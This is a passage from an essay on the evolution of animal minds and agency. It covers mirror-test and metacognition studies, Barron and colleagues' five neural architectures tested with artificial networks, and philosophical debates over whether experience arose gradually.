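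These intermediate cases are good evidence against a simple pass-or-fail line, but the later wrasse experiments don't fit de Waal's ranking well. Two macaques that had got used to a mirror became aggressive again when researchers moved it, whereas six wrasse did not. If we take the results at face value, a fish with a brain weighing less than a gram does better on this test than a monkey. Self-awareness might still come in degrees, but species would be hard to rank on a single scale of mirror understanding.

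Sogawa and colleagues reject both views. They think self-awareness is at least as old as the bony fishes, which appeared about 450 million years ago, and that mirror recognition is a skill that self-aware animals can acquire. Evidence from one species of fish can't establish this. Wrasse recognise one another's faces, and Kohda and colleagues suggested in 2023 that recognising their own is an extension of the same ability. Recognising one's own face could have evolved separately in fish and apes.

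A species' pass or failure in the mirror test may mean little, because it can depend on the colour of the mark. The same six cleaner wrasse failed with blue and green marks and passed with brown ones, so a biologist who had used only blue dye would have classed the species among those that fail. Mirrors are rare in nature, so natural selection is unlikely to have favoured mirror recognition itself. It is more likely a by-product of other abilities, and a sharp difference in test results needn't correspond to a step in evolution.

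### Knowing whether one remembers

In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton asked whether rhesus monkeys know when they have forgotten something. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes his task, in which a monkey saw a picture and had to pick it out after a delay. On some trials it could decline the test and take a less preferred food instead. Monkeys declined more often after long delays. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that they also did better on tests they chose to take than on tests they could not decline.

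Declining after long delays proves little, because a monkey could learn that such tests usually go badly. The difference in accuracy between tests it chooses to take and tests it has to take is more informative. Suppose that after a certain delay a monkey remembers the picture half the time and otherwise guesses among four. It will get 62.5 per cent right if it has to take every test, and the same percentage of the tests it takes if it declines half of them at random. Its score can approach 100 per cent only if it declines the tests on which it has forgotten the picture.

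Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal gave rats a similar choice in 2007. The rats had to classify noises as short or long, but could decline the test for a small guaranteed reward. They declined more often when the noise was of middling length, and so harder to classify. On these difficult noises, they were less accurate when they had to take the test than when they chose to take it.

This result has a simpler explanation. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer nothing and declining 0.6. A rat that gets an easy noise right 95 per cent of the time learns to value answering at 0.95. If it gets a middling noise right only 55 per cent of the time, it learns to value answering at 0.55 and declines. To do this, it needs only the stored values that explain habits. Its hearing also varies a little, so the same noise may sound middling on one trial and clearly long on the next. If it declines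 when the noise sounds middling, it will be more accurate on the tests it accepts, even without monitoring its own uncertainty.

Couchman and colleagues found that monkeys learned to avoid difficult visual judgements even when they received no feedback after individual trials. *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* (Le Pelley, 2012) argued that simple reinforcement learning could still explain this behaviour.

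Hampton's task needs a different explanation, because after a fixed delay nothing in the monkey's surroundings shows whether it still remembers the picture. It must be using a cue of its own, such as the strength of the memory or its own hesitation. It may well have learned by reinforcement to decline the test based on that cue. But if the cue is the memory's strength, the monkey is monitoring its own knowledge and acting on what it finds, which is metacognition as defined here. The associative and metacognitive explanations are then partly compatible. Proust (2019) discusses such cases as procedural metacognition, in which an animal uses signals such as how easily an answer comes but may have no concept of knowledge.

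Transfer to new tasks is the best evidence against the simpler explanations. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that monkeys tended to decline a test when researchers had given them nothing to remember. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, they also used a decline response from an earlier task to avoid difficult questions about which event had come first. Nate Kornell and colleagues let monkeys bet after answering, and they bet high more often when they had been right. Training can't explain everything either, since *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* found that wild monkeys also look for information when they lack it. But they sometimes looked even when they already knew where the food was, so looking alone is weaker evidence.

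The evidence from rats is mixed. In *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, rats looked behind them much more often in a task that required it than in one that didn't, but they could have learned this as a habit. *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* tested only four rats and found no sign of the ability. It also notes that pigeons failed early tests of metacognition and passed later ones with different designs, so a few failures are only weak evidence that a species lacks the ability.

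In *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices*, Perry and Barron gave bees visual problems of varying difficulty and let them avoid choosing. *Honey bees avoiding decisions* (Perry and Barron, 2012) reports that some bees opted out more on difficult problems, did better when they could opt out, and carried this behaviour over to a new task. Stored values could explain the first two findings, because the bees could see which patterns were difficult. Perry replied in The Conversation that calculating uncertainty may be just as simple for a bee's brain as sorting trials by difficulty and remembering how each kind turned out. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show which of the two bees do. The transfer to a new task is better evidence that they calculate uncertainty, though it comes from only a subset of the bees.

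### Separate abilities with a shared base

In the table, a dash means that the studies described here don't report a result.

| Animal | Corollary discharge | Mark test | Metacognition tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode | Yes | – | – |
| Honeybee | – | – | Some bees avoid difficult choices |
| Cleaner wrasse | – | Passes with brown marks | – |
| Rat | – | – | Mixed results |
| Rhesus monkey | Yes | Fails with marks it can only see, unless trained | Passes several kinds |
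| Chimpanzee | – | Some pass | Passes |
| Human | Yes | About 65% pass by 18 months | Passes |

Rhesus monkeys provide the clearest evidence that these abilities can vary independently, since they monitor their memories well but fail the usual mark test. Testing cleaner wrasse for metacognition would be useful because, if they failed, they would show the opposite pattern, and a single scale would be very hard to defend. As related evidence from people, Kohda and colleagues noted in 2022 that some brain damage stops patients recognising themselves in mirrors but leaves them able to understand what others think.

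Some of the other self-models may build on corollary discharge. To discover that a reflection copies its movements, an animal probably has to predict what those movements should look like. But corollary discharge is far from sufficient, since nematodes and crickets have it too, and monkeys have it and still fail the mark test.

There is no strong case that any of the three marks a step. An animal's predictions about its own movements can become more accurate gradually, and each improvement would help it notice prey or danger. Passing the mirror test depends too much on the mark and on what the animal cares about to be good evidence of a step. Metacognition is the most plausible candidate, because an animal that can learn only from cues in its surroundings cannot adjust its behavior when a memory is weak. But a lineage may not have needed a new kind of learning to acquire this ability. A connection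 that let an existing learning system respond to the strength of a memory might have been enough, and such connections could have evolved for one kind of memory at a time.

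## Changes in how information flows through brains

If a single new connection could let an animal act on its memories, transitions may be easier to find in the wiring of brains than in lists of abilities. Barron and colleagues propose five major transitions, each a change in computational architecture, the way information flows through a nervous system. This architecture limits what an animal can compute and learn. Their proposal concerns cognition, including the learning and prediction that agency relies on, but not conscious experience.

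They chose wiring because defining transitions by abilities, such as planning or language, leads to a dilemma. If a new ability was useful as soon as it appeared, ordinary natural selection explains it, and there is no need to call it a major transition. If its benefits came only later, nothing would have made it spread. A change in wiring could instead spread because it saved energy, for example, and allow new abilities to evolve afterwards. But an ability can also be useful at once and have large consequences later, as Ginsburg and Jablonka claim for unlimited associative learning, which weakens the dilemma.

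### Five architectures

In the nematode *C. elegans*, information mostly flows in one direction (feed-forward), from the senses through the brain to the muscles. In a fruit fly's brain, much of the information also flows back (recurrent), from areas that prepare movements to areas that process what the fly senses. Barron and colleagues use differences like this to sort nervous systems into five types and link each to new kinds of learning.

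| Architecture | Example | How information flows | Learning it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | *Hydra* | Locally, between nearby sensory cells and muscles | Habituation, sensitisation and, at least in anemones, simple associations |
| Centralised | Flatworm | From the senses to a brain, then out to the body | Combining different senses, generalising, taking context into account |
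| Recurrent | Insects | Also back from later stages of processing to earlier ones | Linking events across time gaps, simple abstract relationships |
| Laminated | Birds | Through several looping systems that work in parallel and affect one another | Complex sequences, predicting the results of actions over different timescales |
| Reflective | Humans | Along routes that the brain can itself represent and rearrange | Symbolic language, cumulative culture |

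A centralised nervous system can set one priority for the whole body. A flatworm's brain receives signals from the main sense organs and sends commands along parallel nerve cords, so the whole worm approaches food or retreats together. In a recurrent brain, activity can also keep circulating after the stimulus has ended. A bee can then remember a scent until the sugar arrives, as trace conditioning requires.

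The name "laminated" is slightly misleading, because such a brain doesn't need physical layers. Birds have clusters of neurons where mammals have a layered cortex, but Barron and colleagues think the two probably have equivalent architectures. They also class cephalopod brains as laminated. In mammals, loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, identify a goal. Loops between the cortex and the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, refine the movements needed to reach it. With practice, some control shifts from the cortex to the cerebellum.

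Computer scientists call a program reflective if it can read and change its own code. By analogy, a reflective brain can represent the order of its own operations and rearrange them. For example, a person reading a recipe can carry out an unfamiliar series of steps without first discovering it by trial and error. Language makes this much easier, but Barron and colleagues leave open whether reflection required language or the other way around.

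The boundaries between the types are blurred. Barron and colleagues use a flatworm to illustrate a centralised system, but Nejad Kourki lists flatworms among animals whose nervous systems have little integration. He describes integration as a spectrum, from clusters of neurons that serve one part of the body to systems that connect nearly all of it. Many animals are in between, with several nerve cords and scattered ganglia. Even *C. elegans*, which is judged to be feed-forward because of the main direction its signals travel, has some recurrent connections, including feedback from its movement circuit to a temperature-sensing neuron.

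It is also uncertain which kinds of learning belong to which type. Barron and colleagues credit worms with patterning, which requires learning about a combination of cues as a whole, but Bronfman and colleagues knew of no evidence for it in *C. elegans*.

The later types build on the earlier ones but aren't better for every animal. A nematode can survive damage that would cripple an animal with a more complicated nervous system. A central brain also creates a bottleneck, because signals that could have travelled separately have to pass through the same place.

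### Efficiency first, abilities later

A simple architecture can often do the same job as a complicated one if it has enough neurons. In *Explaining Neural Transitions through Resource Constraints*, Klein (2022) argues that more complicated architectures evolved because brains have limited resources. A human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 per cent of its energy. An animal that performs the same tasks with less nervous tissue therefore has an immediate advantage.

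Centralisation can save wiring. Suppose ten parts of a body need to exchange information. Connecting every pair directly takes 45 links, while connecting each part to a centre takes ten. Adding an eleventh part takes ten more links with direct connections but only one more with a centre.

Recurrence can save neurons. Suppose an animal recognises a sound by putting it through the same kind of processing ten times, and each round takes 100 neurons. A feed-forward brain needs ten copies of the circuit, or 1,000 neurons, whereas a recurrent brain can send the signal through one set of 100 neurons ten times. The recurrent brain can also stop early when a rough answer will do. But the circuit is busy until it finishes, and recurrent networks are harder to train.

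Barron and colleagues suggest that a lineage may have gained no new abilities when its architecture changed. Two related species could behave similarly but differ greatly in what their descendants could evolve. Once an animal has a nerve net, for instance, parts of the net can specialise, as the three separate networks in *Hydra* have done. In a laminated brain, several pathways contribute to the same task, so one can take on a new function while the others continue with the old one.

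Learning can also affect later evolution by preserving genetic variety. If a population's usual food disappears and most of its members can learn to eat something else, most survive. Without learning, only the few that happen to be suited to another food would survive, leaving less variation for natural selection to act on when conditions next change.

Barron and colleagues expect these transitions to be hard to reverse, because a lineage that lost its new architecture would also lose the abilities that depend on it. Placozoans may be an exception. Some biologists suspect that they descend from animals with neurons, which would mean their lineage lost its nervous system altogether.

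There is little direct evidence that efficiency came first, because brains rarely fossilise. Barron and colleagues present their account as an explanation of how the transitions could have happened.

These changes need not have been quick. Barron and colleagues write that "Major transitions do not need to be sudden, or inevitable, or dramatic". *The 5 Portals of Cognitive Evolution with Andrew Barron* (2023), from their funder, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, gives a different impression by contrasting major transitions with a gradual increase in cognitive complexity.

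### How a slightly stronger loop could matter

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how a gradual change in a recurrent brain could have large effects on learning. Suppose a group of neurons feeds its activity back to itself and keeps a fraction *w* of a signal at each step, so that *w*ⁿ of the signal remains after *n* steps. Suppose also that the animal can link the signal to a reward only if at least a tenth of it remains when the reward arrives.

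| Fraction kept at each step (*w*) | Signal left after ten steps | Longest gap the animal can learn across |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 3 steps |
| 0.9 | 35% | 21 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 229 steps |

Natural selection could increase *w* a little at a time by strengthening a connection. The same increase has a much larger effect near the top of the scale. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens the longest gap from three steps to four, while going from 0.89 to 0.99 lengthens it from 19 to 229. An experimenter who tested only ten-step gaps would see every animal with *w* below about 0.8 fail and every animal above that pass, and might conclude that the ability had appeared in one leap.

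In this example, an animal either has a loop or doesn't, but the loop's strength can vary by degrees. The first weak loop would make hardly any difference to what the animal could learn. The loop's strength also has an upper limit, because above 1 the signal grows at each step instead of fading, and just below 1 old signals linger and mix with new ones.

Chemical changes inside a cell can hold on to a signal, just as a loop can. *E. coli*, for example, keeps a record of recent food concentrations by tagging its receptors. So an animal that can learn across a time gap doesn't necessarily have a recurrent brain.

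### Testing architectures with artificial networks

Researchers can't change how the brains of insects' ancestors were wired, but they can compare artificial neural networks with different wiring. In *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition*, Voudouris, Barron and colleagues (2025) compared such networks using artificial grammars, which are sets of rules that determine which strings of letters are allowed. For each grammar, they generated 500 allowed and 500 forbidden twelve-letter strings from an alphabet of six letters. They trained the networks on most of these strings and tested them on the rest.

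The feed-forward networks received all twelve letters at once. The recurrent networks moved along the string in steps, receiving between one and twelve letters at each step and carrying over some activity from the step before. Some were plain, while others had gates that controlled how much earlier activity to keep. A gated network can behave as though *w* were high after an important letter and low after an unimportant one. The researchers also made laminated versions of all three types by dividing their inner layers into separate channels. The networks had between 32 and 512 neurons and up to three layers.

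There were seven types of grammar, ranging from simple rules about neighbouring letters to rules linking distant parts of a string. Even some of the simpler types can describe behaviour worth explaining. For example, *How (not) to Talk to a Plant* uses the third type to model how a Venus flytrap, which has no neurons, counts touches.

The table gives the percentage of test strings the networks classified correctly, adjusted for differences such as network size. The last column shows how many percentage points lamination added or took away, averaged over the three types of network.

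| Rule, from simplest to most complex | Feed-forward | Plain recurrent | Gated recurrent | Effect of lamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only certain short sequences may appear | 96.49 | 95.52 | 97.81 | −0.09 |
| Particular sequences must appear | 91.20 | 88.12 | 93.20 | +0.15 |
| Particular sequences must appear exactly once | 92.53 | 89.16 | 93.74 | −0.16 |
| They must also appear in a set order | 92.72 | 90.33 | 93.38 | −0.10 |
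| A pattern must repeat a multiple of two or three times | 86.83 | 87.11 | 89.63 | −0.48 |
| The second half must match the first in a set way | 92.53 | 91.59 | 95.46 | −0.36 |
| The three thirds must match in a set way | 92.77 | 93.23 | 96.50 | −0.54 |

The published tables appear to contain misprints. Two of the plain recurrent scores, for repeated patterns and for matching thirds, have minus signs beside them, which would mean that these networks did worse than feed-forward ones, but the scores are slightly higher. For matching halves, the laminated score is printed as 83.23, but the unlaminated score is 93.59 and the stated difference is only 0.36, so the laminated score should be 93.23. The two tables are consistent if the signs are wrong and the other scores are right.

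Voudouris and colleagues write that plain recurrent networks did significantly worse than feed-forward ones on every grammar except repeated patterns. After correcting for a sign error, plain recurrent networks did worse on five of the seven grammars and slightly better on the most complex. Gated networks did better than both on all seven, with the largest gains over feed-forward networks on the three most complex.

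Lamination made almost no difference on the simpler grammars and slightly reduced accuracy on the more complex ones. Plain recurrent networks lost the most, 0.86 points on average. These results are weak evidence about animal brains, because the channels in the networks stayed separate until the final layer, whereas the parallel systems in a laminated brain influence one another throughout.

### Do a few percentage points make a transition?

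The gated networks' error rates were 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points lower than those of the feed-forward networks. These figures understate the difference somewhat, because the feed-forward networks made few errors to begin with. On the most complex grammar, gating cut the error rate by about half, from 7.2 to 3.5 per cent. But the proportional reduction didn't increase steadily with complexity, since it was 38 per cent on the simplest grammar and only 21 per cent on repeated patterns.

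The larger problem is that recurrence didn't give the networks a new ability, since feed-forward networks already got 93 per cent right on the most complex grammar. Complex grammars are difficult in theory partly because their strings can be any length. When every string has twelve letters, a network can take a shortcut. It can check whether two halves match by comparing letters six places apart, and whether three thirds match by comparing letters four places apart. The recurrent networks did best on these grammars when they saw seven and five letters at a time, respectively, just enough to include both letters being compared. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut works for strings of fixed length.

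A high score therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the rule. *Sequential Structure All the Way Down* reports a similar problem in other networks. All the architectures tested failed to generalise systematically, even with relatively simple grammars, because they had learned which patterns went in which positions. A better test would be to train networks on 12-letter strings and test them on strings of 20 or 30 letters.

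Longer strings would also show the difference between the architectures that looks most like a transition. A recurrent network can process a thirteenth letter, which a feed-forward network built for twelve cannot. Voudouris and colleagues describe this wider range of possible inputs as a qualitative expansion. It follows from the design of the networks, so they didn't need an experiment to establish it, but it could matter a great deal to an animal, because events in the world don't come in sequences of fixed length.

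The poor results of the plain recurrent networks may reveal an obstacle to evolving recurrence. In training, a correction travels backwards through the same steps as the signal and can shrink as the signal does. If it halves at each step, only 0.1 per cent of it reaches a point ten steps earlier, so the network barely learns from what happened then. Gates reduce this problem. Voudouris and colleagues compare the difficulty to the barrier that makes a major transition hard to make and hard to undo. If early recurrent brains had a similar problem, the first loops may have needed some other benefit, such as saving neurons, to spread. But animals don't learn by this training method, so they may not have faced the same barrier.

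The experiment also doesn't test whether efficiency drove the change. Gated units have roughly three times as many adjustable connections as plain recurrent ones, so networks with equal numbers of neurons didn't necessarily use equal resources. The researchers also trained each network separately and didn't let one type evolve into another, so the results can't show what became easier to evolve or how hard the change would be to reverse.

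The experiment does show that wiring affects how well a network of a given size learns in a limited time. That supports one premise of the theory, but it isn't evidence of a major transition as Barron and colleagues define it. To look for such evidence, researchers could evolve populations of networks with and without loops, start them at the same level of performance, and see which adapted sooner to new tasks.

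### Structure and learning as two views of the same events

Barron and colleagues' five transitions resemble the five that Ginsburg and Jablonka propose, which run from the first neurons to human culture. Saberi argues that the two accounts are complementary because they describe the same events at different levels, one in terms of the nervous system's structure and the other in terms of the learning it produces.

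Barron and colleagues' list matches Ginsburg and Jablonka's only roughly. Honeybees have recurrent brains and octopuses have laminated ones, but Ginsburg and Jablonka think both animals have unlimited associative learning. Barron and colleagues also allow that a nerve net can form simple associations, which fits the anemone experiment better than Ginsburg and Jablonka's version does.

The two accounts also explain the transitions differently. Barron and colleagues argue that selection favoured more efficient wiring, with more complex cognition as a by-product. In Ginsburg and Jablonka's account, better learning came first and the nervous system changed to accommodate it. An animal facing a new problem tries various responses and keeps those that work, and similar trial and error among its neurons helps shape its brain as it develops. If the results are useful over many generations, genetic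 changes can make the new arrangement develop more reliably.

A possible objection to this second explanation is that the benefits it relies on came too late to help the first components of unlimited associative learning spread. Saberi replies that simple forms of the new learning may have been useful from early on, and that only evidence about each transition can settle the question.

Saberi also points out that efficiency depends on what an animal needs to do. A larger brain that learns where food is may use more energy but save even more by shortening the search. Once animals behave in new ways, natural selection may favour different wiring, which may in turn allow new behaviour. Saberi thinks both accounts pay too little attention to ecology, which could change whether extra brain tissue is worth the energy it uses. In Mugan and MacIver's simulations, for example, planning improved survival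 in moderate clutter but not in open water, where the energy used by brain tissue for planning would have been wasted.

Structure and learning could well have shaped each other in this way, but the two accounts still disagree about which usually changed first. Saberi allows that the answer may differ between transitions. Comparing closely related species could help to find it. The evidence would favour Barron and colleagues' order if brain architecture varied within a group whose members all learned equally well, and Ginsburg and Jablonka's if learning varied widely within a group that shared the same basic architecture.

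## The case that minds emerged gradually

Barron and colleagues, like Ginsburg and Jablonka, think that minds passed through major transitions, but neither group claims that the transitions were quick. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith goes further and argues that there was probably never a moment when minds switched on. His argument and most of the objections to it are mainly about experience, and some of those objections don't apply to agency.

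### Godfrey-Smith's argument

Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Complex new traits evolve gradually. Sensing, nervous systems and behaviour all developed slowly, and none of them appeared as a finished whole.
2. If materialism is true, meaning that minds are entirely physical, then experience depends on traits like these.
3. Experience must therefore have arisen gradually too, so at some stages it was partly present and partly absent.
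4. Anyone who thinks experience is always either present or absent has to explain how smooth changes in the body suddenly switched it on. That sounds like dualism, the view that the mind is something over and above the physical, unless the body itself changed abruptly at that point.

The third step is the most doubtful, because something assembled slowly can start working all at once. Builders add the stones of an arch one at a time, but the arch can't stand without its wooden frame until the last stone is in place. Godfrey-Smith accepts that a physical jump of this kind is possible in principle, but he wants to see whether a fully graded account can work.

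His gradualism doesn't require a single scale of consciousness. Biologists can agree that organisms differ in complexity without naming the most complex one, because anatomy, genes and life cycles vary separately. His gradualism also doesn't require consciousness to have originated early. If experience depends on something like the cerebral cortex, it could have evolved gradually but late, perhaps only in mammals.

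Gradualism also doesn't imply that minds are everywhere. Godfrey-Smith draws a comparison with height, where recognising that it is a matter of degree doesn't make more people tall. On his view, a gradualist can accept that plants, sponges and single cells all sense and respond to their surroundings without granting each of them some experience.

He compares experience to life, which people might once have thought was simply present or absent. Biologists now see life as a cluster of capacities related to metabolism and reproduction. Viruses have part of the cluster, and once we know which part, there is little point in arguing about whether they are really alive. Experience may likewise be a cluster whose parts have separate histories. An animal with some of the parts wouldn't have a measurable fraction of a human's experience. Integrated information theory, by contrast, identifies experience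 with a single quantity, so anything with a little of that quantity, including some everyday artefacts, has a little experience.

The comparison with life is helpful but incomplete. Hardly anyone thinks a full description of what a virus does would leave anything out, but many people think a full description of a snail's abilities would leave open whether the snail feels anything.

### From single cells to Cambrian animals

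Godfrey-Smith's proposed history begins with minimal cognition, the ability to sense conditions that matter to the organism and respond to them. All known cells have it, and it gives them a point of view in a very thin sense. Animals then developed similar abilities on a larger scale, using nervous systems. He assumes that the first nervous systems mainly coordinated movement, as the separate networks in *Hydra* do. Jellyfish, which swim actively, are more integrated.

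In the Cambrian, hunting and escaping made it valuable to move well and see distant objects. Around this time, bilaterians probably became better at telling the effects of their own movements apart from outside events. Even nematodes have some circuitry for this, but nobody has yet found any in cnidarians.

Godfrey-Smith also points to brain-wide patterns of activity that accompany whatever the animal is doing. Researchers have found them in animals from both main branches of the bilaterians, so they may be older than the Cambrian. A sight, a touch or an internal state such as hunger can alter these patterns at many points, which lets the animal respond to its whole situation at once. He thinks this resembles human experience, in which a scene, a mood and a level of energy combine.

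On this account, experience has no biological function of its own. Acting as animals do means acting from a point of view, so agency explains experience and not the other way round.

This is plausible as a history of agency, but it is harder to see why the result should be experience. Godfrey-Smith finds it hard not to think of such an animal as something like an experiencing being, but he concedes that such intuitions don't count for much. He says much of the account shows only how a gradual origin was possible. He also notes that no living animal has half a nervous system, although he thinks nervous systems almost certainly evolved in stages.

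### Can experience be partly present?

Many philosophers think it makes no sense to call an animal partly conscious. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued in 2016 that a creature is conscious if it has a subjective point of view, and that a creature either has one or doesn't, just as a country either belongs to the United Nations or doesn't. On their view, a mildly sedated person may be conscious of fewer things than someone fully alert, but is not less conscious. If we try to imagine a snail that only half has experiences, we imagine either faint experiences, which are still experiences, or none at all.

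Godfrey-Smith replies that a point of view can be more or less definite, and that phrases such as "the lights are on" lead us to expect a sharp line. *Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) gives a fuller answer. If the snail is a borderline case, there is no definite fact about whether it feels anything, so we can't imagine what it definitely feels like. Schwitzgebel compares demanding that we imagine this to rejecting imaginary numbers because nobody can count 3*i* sheep. This answers the objection but gives no clear picture of a borderline case. Schwitzgebel admits this and thinks a better picture would have to come from a correct theory of consciousness.

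He also argues by elimination that borderline cases exist. Either nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line, or some cases are borderline. He rejects the first two as implausible. A sharp line is hard to defend because most scientific theories link experience to something that comes in degrees. If trace conditioning is the sign of experience, for example, no theory specifies exactly how many seconds the memory has to last.

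A defender of the sharp line could accept that experience comes in degrees and still insist that having a little is quite different from having none. Schwitzgebel asks which animal has only a little. A lizard sees in detail, so if it has any experience, it presumably has a lot. This is a reasonable point about lizards but a weaker one about evolution, since the earliest animals with experience may have had very simple senses.

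The philosopher Peter Carruthers also believes that experience is all-or-nothing, but he concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether a monkey or a bee is conscious. In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, he argues that we each understand experience from our own case, where a mental state is either felt or not. He accepts global workspace theory, and thinks that in humans the broadcast it describes either happens or doesn't. Other animals have systems that only partly resemble ours, and nothing in our concept of experience determines how much resemblance is enough.

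Carruthers's argument is compatible with an entirely gradual history, because he thinks that once we know how an animal's mind works, there is no further fact to discover about whether it has experiences. Godfrey-Smith nevertheless includes him among the philosophers whose views imply that experience began in a single step. Carruthers accepts that his conclusion also applies to human infants, which is awkward. Godfrey-Smith would instead revise the concept of experience, as biologists revised the concept of life, and that seems better than keeping a concept that can't be applied to babies.

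### A sudden physical change

If the brain itself changed abruptly, experience could have appeared suddenly without dualism being true. Water that cools steadily freezes when it reaches a certain temperature, and the broadcast that Carruthers describes in human brains may also depend on crossing a threshold.

Schwitzgebel points out that when water freezes, many of its properties change together. For example, we can cut it into blocks or rest a coin on it. If experience appeared in the same way, we would expect memory, attention and planning to change with it. We don't always see such a combined change when people fall asleep or go under anaesthetic, when infants develop, or when we compare living animals. If experience could change sharply while everything else stayed much the same, experience would make hardly any difference to what animals do. Even freezing has intermediate stages if we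 look closely enough.

This is a good argument against a perfectly sharp line, but it doesn't rule out a fast change. Schwitzgebel accepts that abrupt transitions may be typical when a person becomes conscious of something. A lineage might also have passed through the borderline stages in a few thousand generations, which is very fast for evolution. We can't tell from living species whether this happened.

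### The gap between humans and other animals

Some psychologists place a sharp break much later in evolution, between humans and other animals. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin’s mistake*, argue that many animals can learn relations they perceive, such as which of two animals is dominant, but that only humans can reason about relations between relations. For example, preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, even though a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. The claim is about thinking rather than experience, but it bears on agency because such reasoning lets people apply what they know about causes to unfamiliar situations.

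The main animal test is a matching task. An animal that sees two identical shapes, AA, has to choose another identical pair, BB, over a mismatched pair, CD. If it sees two different shapes, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and baboons have passed versions of this test, but Penn and colleagues think an animal could pass just by judging how varied each display looks.

A 2001 experiment with two baboons and two people supports them. Both species learned the task with displays of 16 icons that were either all the same or all different. The researchers then reduced the sample to two icons. People did about as well as before. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but no better than chance when they were different.

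Entropy, a measure of variety, explains the baboons' results. A display of *n* different icons has an entropy of log₂ *n*, so 16 different icons score 4 and two different icons score 1. Identical icons score 0 however many there are. Reducing the number of icons therefore made "different" displays look more like "same" displays, whose entropy stayed at 0.

This is good evidence about how those two baboons solved the task, but it doesn't show how apes solve it. Three orangutans and a gorilla passed with pairs of items, and Penn and colleagues say that these apes could also have compared variety. If so, passing this test can't show that any animal reasons about relations. A better test would use relations that the animal can't match by variety, like the one between a bird and its nest.

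Penn and colleagues trace the difference to how humans represent roles. We can think of "mother" as a role that anyone might fill, whereas an animal seems to recognise mothers by features such as their sex and behaviour. Penn and colleagues think one added system for handling roles contributes to language, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. Otherwise, they argue, humans would have had to evolve a separate mechanism for each within a few million years, while no other species evolved any.

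Despite the title of their paper, they largely agree with Darwin about the pace of evolution. They write that all biological differences are ultimately a matter of degree, that this one must have evolved mostly in small steps, and that gaps between living species largely reflect the extinction of intermediates. Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, calls the extinction of our closest relatives the real reason for the apparent gap and considers it premature to explain the gap by a single trait.

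Other critics think upbringing may explain more of the difference. *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (Wasserman, 2008) suggests that animals might reason better about relations if they had the right early experiences. *Taking symbols for granted?* (Lupyan, 2008) agrees that animals don't reason about relations as humans do, but asks whether external symbols such as words are responsible for the difference. Penn and colleagues reply that even the most intensively trained apes, dolphins and parrots fall far short of an average person, so human children must be born with some additional potential.

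That is convincing, but the inborn difference could still be fairly small. Penn and colleagues accept that language improves reasoning about relations and that this reasoning helps children learn language. A slight initial advantage could grow into a large one through this cycle, so we can't use the difference between adult humans and apes to judge how much the brain had to change.

### Which arguments apply to agency?

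The case for gradual evolution is simpler for agency than for experience. Almost everyone agrees that learning and planning depend on the nervous system, so the argument doesn't need a disputed premise about materialism. Partial cases are also easy to describe. A rat can act partly from habit and partly for a goal, and we can describe this without imagining what it is like to be the rat.

Carruthers's argument doesn't apply to agency either, because we don't understand agency only from our own case. Researchers can define its components by what animals do. A sudden physical change is still possible. The first brain that could plan two steps ahead, for example, may have gained that ability abruptly. Agency as a whole could be graded even if some of its components are all-or-nothing.

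The biologist Michael Levin extends the idea of graded agency much further. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he places machines, cells, animals and people on a continuum according to what it takes to change their behaviour. We have to rebuild a clock to change what it does, but we can reset a thermostat, train a dog with rewards and persuade a person with reasons. Levin also compares agents by how far their goals reach in space and time. A bacterium's goals concern its immediate surroundings, while a person may work for something that will happen after their death.

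The obvious objection to Levin's continuum is that it is too permissive. If a thermostat has a little agency, the word no longer separates things that pursue goals from things that people find convenient to describe that way. Levin could reply, as Godfrey-Smith does about height, that a low position on a continuum doesn't make something an agent in the ordinary sense. He also thinks experiments should determine a system's position. The continuum is a useful reminder to look for agency in unfamiliar places, but researchers can't tell from successful training whether an action is habitual or goal-directed, so they still need tests such as outcome devaluation.

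### Profiles instead of a ranking

If minds vary in several ways, researchers can describe each species by a profile. In 2020, Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton proposed such profiles for conscious experience, using five dimensions: the richness of an animal's sensory experience, the richness of its good and bad feelings, how unified its experience is at one moment, how continuous that experience is over time, and its sense of self.

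Veit (2022), in *The Origins of Consciousness or the War of the Five Dimensions*, welcomes the approach but objects that the proposed tests come from research on humans. He also criticises the suggestion that birds are like people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated. Birds lack the main connection between the upper halves of the brain, but the lower parts are connected and make up a larger share of the brain than in humans.

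Veit thinks feelings of good and bad came first, and unity and continuity came later. This order is possible, but part of his argument is that a simpler starting point would make the origin of experience easier to explain, which is a reason to investigate the idea but not evidence that it is true.

Profiles don't settle whether experience began gradually. As Godfrey-Smith points out, someone who believes in a sharp line can say that all the animals with profiles are definitely conscious and differ only in how rich their experience is.

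Veit and Christian de Weerd also disagree about where research should start. Veit (2025), in *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, wants to begin with the simplest forms of experience, though he also uses evidence from humans. De Weerd prefers to begin with experiments on people and work outwards, and thinks this is compatible with a gradual origin. The choice of method therefore doesn't settle whether minds emerged in steps or by degrees.

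Profiles are easier to apply to agency, because researchers can observe the relevant abilities more directly. Godfrey-Smith (2017), in *Animal Evolution and Subjective Experience*, compares how well animals sense the world with how they evaluate what happens to them. Bees do well on both. Spiders have complex senses and behaviour, but he found no good evidence that they learn from the results of their actions. Snails and slugs show some learning of this kind but have simpler eyes. He warns that this comparison may exaggerate the differences, since it is hard to show that an animal lacks an ability.

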